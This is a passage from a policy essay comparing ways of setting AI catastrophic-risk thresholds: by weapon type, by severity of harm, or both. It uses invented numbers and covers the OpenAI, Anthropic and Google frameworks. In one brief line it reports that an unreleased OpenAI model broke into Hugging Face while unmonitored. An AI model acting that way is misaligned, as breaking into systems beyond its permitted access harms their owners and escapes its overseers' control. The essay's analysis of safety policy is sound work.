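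The Johns Hopkins comments of December 2024 were about biological design tools, such as models that propose new proteins, not chatbots. The center counted hundreds of these tools, many from university groups with little money. It judged regular human red-teaming before release "currently infeasible" and wanted developers to rely more on automated tests. By 2026 OpenAI was bringing in outside testers for its major chatbots, so the judgement does not describe the richest companies today, but it may still hold for a university laboratory that releases a protein model.

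On secrecy, the center also recommended small teams of vetted CBRN experts, no public release of detailed results, and a secure platform where developers, agencies and trusted evaluators could exchange them. It preferred that nobody try to draw out a design tool's most dangerous abilities, since the attempt might produce a new harmful design. Testers could instead check whether the tool can alter a harmless microbe in a comparable way.

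These costs favour separate teams. Once a company has found, vetted and paid a group of virologists, its cheapest next test is another virology test. Separate teams also limit leaks. If a company has four teams of ten specialists, one for each weapon type, and each team keeps its findings to itself, only ten people know any given secret. Merging the teams would raise that to forty without improving the grading, because the other thirty could not judge the answers.

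But the saving is not permanent. Ahmad and colleagues recommend turning the specialists' prompts and judgements into automated tests. Each converted test needs fewer specialists, so a single team could then run the tests for several weapon types. The cost argument is strongest for work that nobody knows how to automate, such as judging whether an idea for a new pathogen is any good.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

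In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the summary of the newspaper's report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risk. Constantin commented that no single team now had the whole picture.

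An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." She added the denial to her article on 18 August and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carried the same statement. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin updated her article.

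The two accounts conflict over whether a central team still exists. In both, different people lead the work on biology and on cybersecurity, so the company divides this work by field of expertise.

This is modest support for the argument. According to the report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing, and a company might divide its staff by subject for management reasons unrelated to who can grade a test. The divisions also don't match the weapon types. One leader covers both biology and chemistry, and OpenAI mentioned nobody for nuclear or radiological weapons in its statement.

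### From separate experts to separate thresholds

Tests that need different experts can still share one threshold. An insurer may have a hydrologist assess a building's flood risk and a fire engineer its fire risk, then apply one limit on expected losses to both. Similarly, a developer could let virologists and nuclear engineers run their own tests and still apply a single limit on the harm that a model may make possible.

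OpenAI's thresholds don't follow the professions either. The testers of GPT-6.2 included pandemic scientists and specialists in laboratory automation, but OpenAI has no separate threshold for each group. Chemists and virologists train separately, but OpenAI covers both fields with one pair of thresholds. If every body of expertise justified its own threshold, biology would need several and chemistry at least one.

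Even after experts build and run a test, the developer must still decide how much ability is too much. Specialists built Sequitur's laboratory simulation and ran the model through it, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had not yet decided what result would be a cause for concern.

Secrecy strengthens the argument. A company that wants one limit for all weapon types needs somebody to compare the evidence, and its own staff may not be allowed to see the nuclear part. The cleared experts would then have to apply the limit themselves, but they could use the same limit as everyone else. A company might ask each panel whether a model gives a small group a materially better chance of killing more than 1,000 people, and the NNSA could answer yes or no without revealing its reasons. The NNSA has already used secret work to produce a list of warning signs that can be used outside a secure room. The company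 would have to take the answer on trust, as readers must take the pandemic scientists' verdict on GPT-6.2.

The panels might not be able to answer that question reliably. A virologist can say whether a protocol would work, but estimating how many people the resulting virus would kill is a job for an epidemiologist, and whether anyone would try is a question for an intelligence analyst. Technical specialists are best placed to judge whether something would work, and what counts as working depends on the weapon. This is a good reason to phrase the thresholds they apply in the terms of their own field, such as help with a particular kind of laboratory work.

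The need for different experts to test each weapon type does not justify letting those experts decide where the threshold belongs. The Johns Hopkins center employs biosecurity specialists, yet it used severity to choose among the many biological abilities a model might have, asking evaluators to begin with those that could lead to pandemic-level harm. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, wanted red-teaming paired with "externally specified thresholds". An outside body setting those thresholds would need a common measure to compare a virologist's verdict with a nuclear engineer's, and neither profession can supply one from its own expertise.

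## The case for organising by severity of harm

People who would organise safety work by severity propose a common measure, the probability that a model leads to a harm of a given size. They think a developer should first ask how much risk of mass death the public would accept, then consider weapons as some of the ways a model could exceed that limit.

### A limit on probability and severity

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, set out this position in detail. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long used limits of this kind. In symbols, a risk threshold amounts to:

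P(H ≥ S) ≤ p

H is the harm from a single event, such as the number of people it kills. S is the severity the limit applies to, say 1,000 deaths. P(H ≥ S) is the estimated probability that an event at least that severe happens within a stated period, such as a year. The lowercase p is the highest probability that whoever sets the limit will accept. The formula doesn't include the type of weapon, so an event that kills 1,200 people counts the same whether the cause is a virus, a nerve agent or a hacked dam.

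A limit that sets one probability for one death toll, such as 1,000, ignores an event that kills 999. Regulators in other industries more often set several pairs of numbers, which trace a line on a graph of yearly frequency against deaths. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold, so the Dutch regulator treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as much worse than a hundred accidents with 10 deaths each.

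When AI adds to a danger that already exists, as it often does, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the absolute increase in risk that the model causes. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people is 50 in 100,000 without a new model and 53 in 100,000 with it. The model adds 3 in 100,000, so a developer with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would have to add safeguards or hold the model back, whichever weapon accounts for the increase.

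Separate limits for each weapon type also add up. If a developer allowed an extra risk of 1 in 100,000 for each of the four types, the total could reach about 4 in 100,000. Rocket launches offer a precedent for a single limit. The US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. To simplify licensing, it switched to one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total allowed barely changed, and the rule no longer sets limits by physical cause, although someone still has to estimate each danger before adding them up.

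### From the limit to a capability threshold

A company can apply such a limit directly by estimating a model's risk before a large training run or a release and comparing the estimate with the limit. Most industries with risk thresholds use them this way. The company can instead use the limit to decide how capable a model may become before extra safeguards apply.

Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using the risk limit indirectly, because testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk. The company sets the limit, maps how a model's abilities could lead to deaths, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

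The invented novices in the earlier example had a 2% chance of getting through the laboratory stage of a biological attack and a 10% chance of completing everything else. Suppose that a successful attack would kill at least 1,000 people, and that one such group tries every hundred years on average. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then 2 in 100,000. If the developer will accept an increase of 1 in 100,000, a model may raise the laboratory chance from 2% to 3% at most, so the capability threshold should be set at 3%. The limit on added risk is the same for every weapon, but the capability threshold derived from it here is specific to laboratory help.

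For both uses, Koessler and colleagues want the limit to inform the decision without settling it. A company might keep a capability threshold that allows more estimated risk than the limit, because the ability brings large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. If a company applies the limit directly and a model exceeds it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who could have a veto. The limits could count for more in the decision as estimates improve. Ideally, regulators would set the limits, since the public would bear much of the harm and companies have weaker incentives to prevent it.

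### Deaths, whatever the cause

The simplest argument for organising by severity of harm is moral, since the public has the same interest in not dying from a nerve agent as in not dying from a virus. Koessler and colleagues put this first among their reasons, arguing that a risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless.

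Existing regulation fits the argument poorly. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If regulators cared only about the number of deaths, these figures should be much closer together. Part of the gap may exist because people accept more danger from activities they need more. That would not justify different limits for different weapons, because the activity is a company releasing one model, whichever weapon is considered. It might justify different safeguards, since blocking answers about biology probably hinders medical researchers more than blocking answers about weapon physics hinders anyone.

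The weapon type is also a poor guide to the size of an attack. The radioactive source in Goiânia killed four people and a nuclear explosion could kill many thousands, but both fall under CBRN. The range can be just as wide within one type, since a biological attack might poison a handful of people with a toxin or start a pandemic that kills millions.

Developers' thresholds rarely distinguish small attacks from large ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) includes six companies' biological thresholds as of May 2025. Google DeepMind's referred to a "mass casualty event" but gave no number. Amazon's covered help that would let a non-expert reliably make and use a CBRN weapon of any size. Those of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI described the attacker and the help but did not specify a number of casualties. Some companies, including OpenAI, address scale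 by defining severe harm elsewhere in their policies. But a tester working only from the threshold cannot tell whether it covers help with a weapon that might kill five people.

### The worst biological harms first

Some researchers use severity to set priorities within a single weapon type. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue that evaluators should test first for abilities that could lead to harm on the scale of a pandemic. Most of them worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which later made the same recommendation to the US government.

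They would ask whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm, "regardless of human intent", so that a laboratory accident counts as well as an attack. By large-scale harm they mean new pandemics in people, similar outbreaks in animals or plants, and other widespread damage to the environment. Once such an outbreak begins, there may be little chance to stop it. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning", because that question is ambiguous, leaves out too much and is hard to apply to models that are not chatbots.

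Part of the argument for organising tests by severity is practical. Nobody could test a model for every possible accident or crime involving biology, and the resulting restrictions would do too much damage to science and to preparation for disease. Organising by severity gives evaluators a reason not to test for small harms.

Pannu and colleagues chose the abilities by drawing on existing government policy on research that others could misuse, which already singles out work that would, for example, make a pathogen spread more easily. They therefore select abilities by severity, but the abilities are biological, and only biologists could turn them into tests. Pannu and colleagues give no minimum number of deaths, and a count of human deaths would miss the animal and plant outbreaks they include. They acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify how much a model must speed up dangerous work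 before it matters.

Anthropic also cites severity when it explains its early focus on biology in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). The company argues that the consequences could be unusually severe because a virus can spread. It adds that the material obstacles have shrunk, as gene synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory equipment easier to get, while AI lowers the obstacles of knowledge and skill. Anthropic places the danger among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

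Severity alone would not have led Anthropic to single out biology, just as it does not explain OpenAI's choice of tests. Anthropic singles out biology because an attack could be severe and is becoming more plausible, and that plausibility depends on the same facts about bottlenecks that support testing by weapon type. The company gives no figure for severity or plausibility. It says it also works on cyberattacks, fraud and influence operations, but it does not compare their likely harms with those of a biological attack.

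### Routes that are on no list

Pannu and colleagues also object to regulating dangerous organisms by listing them, as governments have often done. Experts have criticised this approach for over a decade, partly because biotechnology lets people move traits from one organism to another. Lists make rules easy to follow, but they can also make officials feel falsely secure and watch less carefully for new dangers. An expert panel of the US National Academies concluded that it was futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology.

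A list of weapon types has the same weakness on a larger scale. A developer that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear help, and perhaps for help with cyberattacks, has no particular reason to test for help with mass killing by other means. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies, most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A limit on P(H ≥ S) covers every route to harm in principle, because it doesn't depend on a list of routes.

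Whoever estimates the probability can include only the routes that somebody has thought of. Koessler and colleagues accept that mapping every route is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, and they suggest starting with a few key scenarios. An unforeseen route would therefore be missing from the estimate, just as it would be missing from tests organised by weapon type. The severity approach still has a smaller advantage, because the limit already applies to any new route that somebody discovers, and nobody has to agree on a new category first.

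Rules based on severity can also end up listing specific threats. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* described a draft federal law that Anthropic had been pitching to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's severity floor, but only if the harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. That leaves out nerve agents. The draft was confidential until Politico obtained it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and an Anthropic spokesperson said it included "sensible policies".

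### One scale for weapons and cyberattacks

If a company estimates every risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, it can set the same limit for each and divide its safety work accordingly. Without a shared unit, it might accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from chemical weapons without knowing it. Koessler and colleagues note that comparable estimates would be enough to reveal the imbalance, even if the company set no limits.

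Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put cyber and biological risks on one scale. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the average harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They also apply a multiplier for how the developer releases the model, because people can alter a downloadable model more freely.

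The cyber calculation starts from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For comparison, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. Anterola and colleagues describe most of the other inputs as their own illustrative values. They found the evidence on biology too thin to support any figure. The common scale therefore gives a rough figure for cyber and none for biology, which is not yet enough to decide how a company should split its effort between the two.

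The exercise exposed differences between companies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", whereas OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, such as running an entire cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. A model could meet OpenAI's description without reaching Google DeepMind's level of harm. Anthropic had dropped cyber from its thresholds in February 2026, although it still tested for cyber abilities. Because all three companies test for cyber abilities, a reader would have to compare their policies by expected harm, rather than by subject, to see whose limit is strictest.

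Expected harm differs from the quantity in Koessler and colleagues' formula. A thousand attacks that each kill one person have the same expected harm as one attack that kills a thousand, but only the single large attack counts towards P(H ≥ 1,000). The difference matters for cybercrime because its yearly cost is the total from many separate incidents, while California's law concerns a single incident. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and treat the $500 billion only as an order of magnitude.

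A shared scale also needs a way to convert between lives and money. Koessler and colleagues count the value of a human life among the "thorny normative judgments" that a limit requires. Lawmakers already come close to setting such a value, since a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion implies $20 million per casualty, although they may not have meant the two figures to be equivalent.

### The difficulty of estimating the risk

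*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, compares limits on computing power, capability, outcomes and risk, and finds that risk thresholds have "the most direct link between risk and societal impact". But the Forum doubts that anyone can apply them yet. Aviation regulators can limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail, whereas AI has little history, may fail in new ways, and affects society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum's biosafety brief also says that risk thresholds measure risk directly but are difficult to implement reliably. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise.

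The Forum's members have an interest in this conclusion because they would have to obey any strict limit. But Koessler and colleagues, who have argued for risk thresholds, also call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of such thresholds. In the example of the invented novices, the result depends heavily on a guess about how often a group tries. If one group tried once every ten years instead of once every hundred, the same limit would allow a model to raise the chance of laboratory success only from 2% to 2.1%. A trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could not have detected a change that small. A developer would know what its model can do but not which guess was right, because governments hold the intelligence on how many people want to carry out such attacks.

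A numerical limit also gives companies a reason to estimate low. A company that wants to release a model can choose convenient assumptions, and the result will still look precise. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the total. The steps they list for a biological attack, from having the idea to releasing the agent, make up a threat chain. Dividing the estimate among assessors therefore requires the same breakdown by weapon type that the rival approach starts from.

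Supporters of risk thresholds reply that developers already make judgements about severity without stating them. A company that releases a model has accepted some probability that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, even if nobody wrote the figure down. The choice of which domains to test depends on a similar judgement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of the non-profit's review of AI companies, Google DeepMind attributed its choice to early research into which areas were most likely to lead to severe harm, but described no formal method. Stelling and colleagues add that without an explicit limit, a company defines acceptable risk through the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders then find it hard to examine the implicit limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

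Capability thresholds also require judgement. In its biosafety brief, the Forum notes that every company's threshold depends on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and that developers must decide for themselves what it means.

This reply refutes the view that testing by weapon type avoids judgements about severity, but it does not show that an explicit number would be accurate. If a written estimate spanned a thousandfold range, critics could at least see which assumption produced the range, but a company could not use the estimate to decide whether to release a model whose risk might be above or below the limit.

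### Numerical limits in practice

As of late 2026, no developer or government appears to have adopted a numerical risk threshold for AI, meaning a stated probability of harm of a stated severity. When sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risks, they could base them on model capabilities, estimates of risk or other measures. Most chose capabilities. In April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* still contrasted AI companies' reliance on capability thresholds with the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from that September, thresholds remained largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" were too imprecise to enforce consistently. Some companies may have revised their policies since then.

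The closest cases have a severity but no numerical probability, as the table shows. The Dutch nuclear rule is there for contrast.

| Rule | Severity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, cyber threshold | "Severe scale" | No figure |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" |
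| Anthropic's draft federal law | Same figures as SB 53 | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" |
| Dutch nuclear limit | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year |

Some company policies use numbers, but not to estimate the probability of harm. METR observed that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, but benchmarks measure ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records one framework whose quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks apply to the model's answers, not to the chance of an attack. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* begins with catastrophic outcomes, as a supporter of organising by severity would want, but it defines its thresholds by how substantially a model would contribute to a scenario that could produce one, and puts no probability on the outcome.

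The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies and national laboratories write a single hazard scale for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The scale would be based on the hazard categories for US nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The proposal gives the agencies six months to publish the levels and leaves them to decide what would place an AI model at each one.

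## Schemes that use both: weapon type for the test, severity for the threshold

A developer can combine the two approaches in a two-axis scheme, which uses weapon type to design the tests and severity to set the thresholds. No developer appears to have published a complete scheme of this kind, but several use parts of one.

### From one limit to several thresholds

The developer first chooses a severity floor and the highest probability it will tolerate, which together make a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues proposed. Suppose it decides that, for each weapon type, its model may add at most 1.5 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

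Next it lists the weapon types that could plausibly do that much harm. If the floor is 1,000 deaths, nuclear and biological weapons clearly belong on the list, but radiological weapons are doubtful. If the floor were $1 billion of damage, the case for including radiological weapons would be much stronger, because contamination is expensive to clean up.

For each type on the list, the developer finds the bottleneck and asks the relevant specialists to build tests around it. OpenAI already does something similar in biology. Its Preparedness Framework divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), and specialists write tests that cover them. A two-axis scheme would also need an estimate of how many attackers fail at each stage.

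Finally, the developer works out how much a model could help with each weapon type before it broke the common limit. A simple version of the calculation is:

yearly risk = N × s × k

If N is the number of attempts per year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and k is the chance that a successful attack kills at least 1,000 people, then N × s × k is the expected number of such attacks per year. When this number is small, it is almost the same as the probability of at least one such attack in a year. If L is the increase in this number that the developer will accept, and the model affects only the success rate, then the model may multiply s by at most 1 + L / (N × s × k).

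### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. An attempt counts as a success if the attackers obtain the weapon and use it as planned, however many people it harms.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | 5% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance that a success kills 1,000 or more (k) | 0.1% | 20% | 0.001% |
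| Yearly risk without the model | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Highest yearly risk allowed with it | 2.5 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 1.51 in 10,000 |
| Factor by which the success rate may rise | 2.5 | 1.75 | 151 |

In this example, chemical attacks are fairly common and quite often succeed, but they almost never kill 1,000 people. Biological attacks are rare and nearly always fail, but one in five successful ones kills at least that many. The limit allows the chemical success rate to rise from 5% to 12.5%, and the biological rate from 0.5% to 0.875%.

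The radiological factor has no practical meaning, since a 10% success rate can rise at most tenfold, to 100%. Even if every attempt succeeded, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000, far below the limit. A developer with this floor could choose not to set a capability threshold for radiological help and justify the decision with this calculation.

Suppose tests show that a model doubles the success rate for every weapon type. It would add 1 in 10,000 to the chemical risk, 2 in 10,000 to the biological risk and 1 in 1,000,000 to the radiological risk, so only the biological increase would exceed the limit. A threshold of "doubles the success rate" for all three types would therefore be too lenient for biological weapons and too strict for chemical ones.

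Testers still can't measure a success rate, because nobody can run the attack, so the developer has to convert it into a result at the bottleneck. If the biological rate of 0.5% came from a 5% chance of getting through the laboratory stage and a 10% chance of completing the rest, the laboratory chance could rise to 8.75%, which would be the capability threshold for biology. To detect a rise from 5% to 8.75% reliably by the usual statistical standards, an uplift trial would need about 700 people in each group, compared with the 76 and 77 that Hong and colleagues had.

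### If AI also brings more attackers

The factors in the table assume that the model does not change the number of attempts, but a capable assistant could encourage people who would never have tried otherwise. If attempts and success rate both rise, their factors multiply, and the product must stay below 2.5 for chemical weapons and 1.75 for biological ones.

If attempts doubled, the chemical success rate could rise only from 5% to 6.25% before the risk exceeded the limit. The same doubling would raise the biological risk from 2 to 4 in 10,000, which is over the limit, even if the model made no attacker more capable. The radiological risk would stay within the limit unless attempts rose about fifteenfold and all succeeded.

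This may exaggerate the effect of newcomers, who would probably be less competent than the people already trying. If the extra biological attempts succeeded only 0.1% of the time, they would add 0.4 in 10,000 and stay within the limit. A developer therefore needs to know both how many new attackers there are and who they are, and cannot learn either by testing a model.

A model could also change k, for example by helping attackers design a more dangerous agent. In the chemical column, a rise in k from 0.1% to 0.25% would use up the whole allowance even with no extra attempts or successes. An uplift trial that recorded only whether people completed their tasks would not detect this rise.

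### What the choice of limit decides

Because the example has a separate allowance for each weapon type, a model could add 1.5 in 10,000 through chemistry, the same through biology and almost nothing through radiological attacks. Together these would double the total risk from 3 in 10,000 to about 6. A developer that wanted to cap the total increase at 1.5 in 10,000 would have to divide that amount among the weapon types. A model that raised the chemical and biological success rates by half would use all of it, adding 0.5 in 10,000 from chemistry and 1 in 10,000 from biology.

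The floor matters at least as much. Suppose it drops to 10 deaths while attempts and success rates stay the same, and that one in ten successful chemical attacks and two in five successful biological ones reach it. The chemical risk becomes 1 in 100 a year and the biological risk 4 in 10,000. The chemical risk was the smaller of the two at 1,000 deaths, but it is now 25 times the biological risk, even though the weapons and the model are the same.

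Something like this could happen under the real rules. Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-agent attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, which is far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework unless most of the illnesses were grave. But one of the attacks could cross California's much lower threshold. Putting biology first makes sense for OpenAI's threshold, but the same reasoning does not necessarily apply to California's.

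The example leaves out nuclear weapons, though they belong on any list with a threshold of 1,000 deaths. The calculation would be the same, but people with security clearances would have to supply some of the numbers.

### OpenAI: High, Critical and the end of a nuclear category

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, put chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats in a single category, graded from low to critical. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI dropped the two bottom grades because they had played no part in its decisions. It kept High, which covers abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which covers abilities that open a new route with no ready precedent.

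For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treats as most dangerous. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

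OpenAI describes the harm it associates with each threshold. For High, this is a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks by non-state groups using known agents. For Critical, it is the spread of an ability that "could cause millions of deaths", with few defences available to society. Severity explains why each threshold matters, but a tester can judge whether a model has reached High by checking whether it helps novices with known agents, without estimating how many people might die.

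A model at High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI has since applied the upper level, Critical, to a model for the first time, in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover and exploit new weaknesses in many strongly defended systems without step-by-step human direction. The designation is based on this ability and does not require an estimate of how much damage such attacks would do.

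The gap between High and Critical is wide. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family, from the flagship to the cheapest, as High for biological and chemical risk. Four months later, OpenAI gave the more advanced GPT-6.2 models the same rating. The risk might have grown a lot or hardly at all between the cheapest GPT-5.6 model and the largest GPT-6.2 model, and the level would be the same either way. With a numerical limit like the one in the worked example, the company would at least have to say which it believed.

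An outside critic raised a related problem in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The critic was moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and pointed out that the framework contains little about the tests themselves, so readers have to look in OpenAI's test reports to find out what evidence counts. A full two-axis scheme would include the step from the limit to the pass mark.

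The 2025 rewrite also ended regular testing for nuclear and radiological weapons and moved both types into OpenAI's Research Categories. OpenAI said that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. It also cited the need for fissile material and specialised equipment, and the secrecy that limits what it can study. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, and it tests whether they do.

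These reasons concern obstacles and measurement, and they do not suggest that a nuclear attack would be less severe. Within the new category, OpenAI ranks by severity, putting nuclear research ahead of radiological research because nuclear risks are likely to be much graver. Under the worked example's floor of 1,000 deaths, by contrast, a developer could remove radiological weapons from its list based on the numbers alone, but it would have to keep nuclear weapons and find somebody with clearance to assess them. OpenAI says it will consult US national security officials about how to do so.

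OpenAI's 2023 categories included persuasion, meaning a model's power to change people's beliefs. The company removed the category in 2025 because the risks did not fit OpenAI's criteria for severe harm, and now handles them through other policies.

Constantin reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had concluded that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. One reason was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, new monitoring had not been running on that model because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. Any scheme that switches on safeguards at a given level of ability is vulnerable to this kind of mistake, including a two-axis scheme, which also ends in a capability threshold.

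### Anthropic: from CBRN to CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic describes its policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. At first the condition covered all four weapon types. In its October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company set a threshold at the point where a model could meaningfully assist someone with a basic technical background in creating or deploying CBRN weapons. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), it added a higher threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially improve the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes.

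Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The current text, version 3.4 (2026), took effect in July and has two weapons thresholds, usually called CB-1 and CB-2, both limited to chemical and biological weapons.

CB-1 covers existing weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets that team do, from design to deployment, what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred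 world-leading specialists.

CB-2 has the closest thing to a severity floor among Anthropic's weapons thresholds. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it means weapons that could cause events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Countries reported about seven million deaths from that disease, so the floor is far above OpenAI's "thousands" and California's 50. CB-1 has no such footnote, and its "catastrophic damages" could mean anything from a bad attack on a city to a pandemic.

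Anthropic had rewritten CB-2 in version 3.3, in May 2026. The earlier threshold was whether a model could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms. The new threshold is whether the model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic wrote in its log that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern", and ConductAtlas reports that the company described the change as a clarification.

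There is a case for that description, since the new wording identifies the bottleneck and the old wording identified only the attacker. Testers can now check whether a capable team without the specialist can do the specialist's part. But a model could help such a team a great deal without being able to replace one of the best few hundred people in the field. That model might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one, so the revision may have made the threshold harder to reach in practice, whatever the company intended.

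The revision tied CB-2 more closely to weapon type, but the duties Anthropic sets at the threshold concern severity of harm. At both levels, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about probability and severity, stated in words rather than numbers. Crossing the capability threshold therefore obliges a developer to argue about risk, as it would in a two-axis scheme that had fixed its risk limit first.

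This part is only a recommendation to the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that Anthropic commits unconditionally to less. Whatever its competitors do, it will keep at least its existing protections, including filters on dangerous conversations, limits on access and security controls.

The current table of thresholds has no row for nuclear or radiological weapons. The nearest row covers automated research, for models that could dramatically speed up top research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security. Anthropic gives weapons development as one example of such a field, which could in principle include nuclear work by a state. For now, though, its tests for that row look only at research on AI itself. They don't test for the kind of help Allison and Herzog worried about, which is a model making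 competent nuclear engineers faster.

### Google: two levels that differ by severity

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which covers Google DeepMind's models, comes nearest to putting severity into the thresholds themselves. It keeps all four CBRN weapon types in one domain, and its main thresholds are called "Critical Capability Levels". To define one, Google studies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm through them. Like the two-axis scheme, this method works from the harm back to the ability.

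A model reaches Google's critical level for CBRN if, in Google's test scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The 2025 version of the threshold referred to a "mass casualty event", which suggested a single incident with many victims. Expected harm could also include many smaller attacks, depending on how Google interprets "at severe scale".

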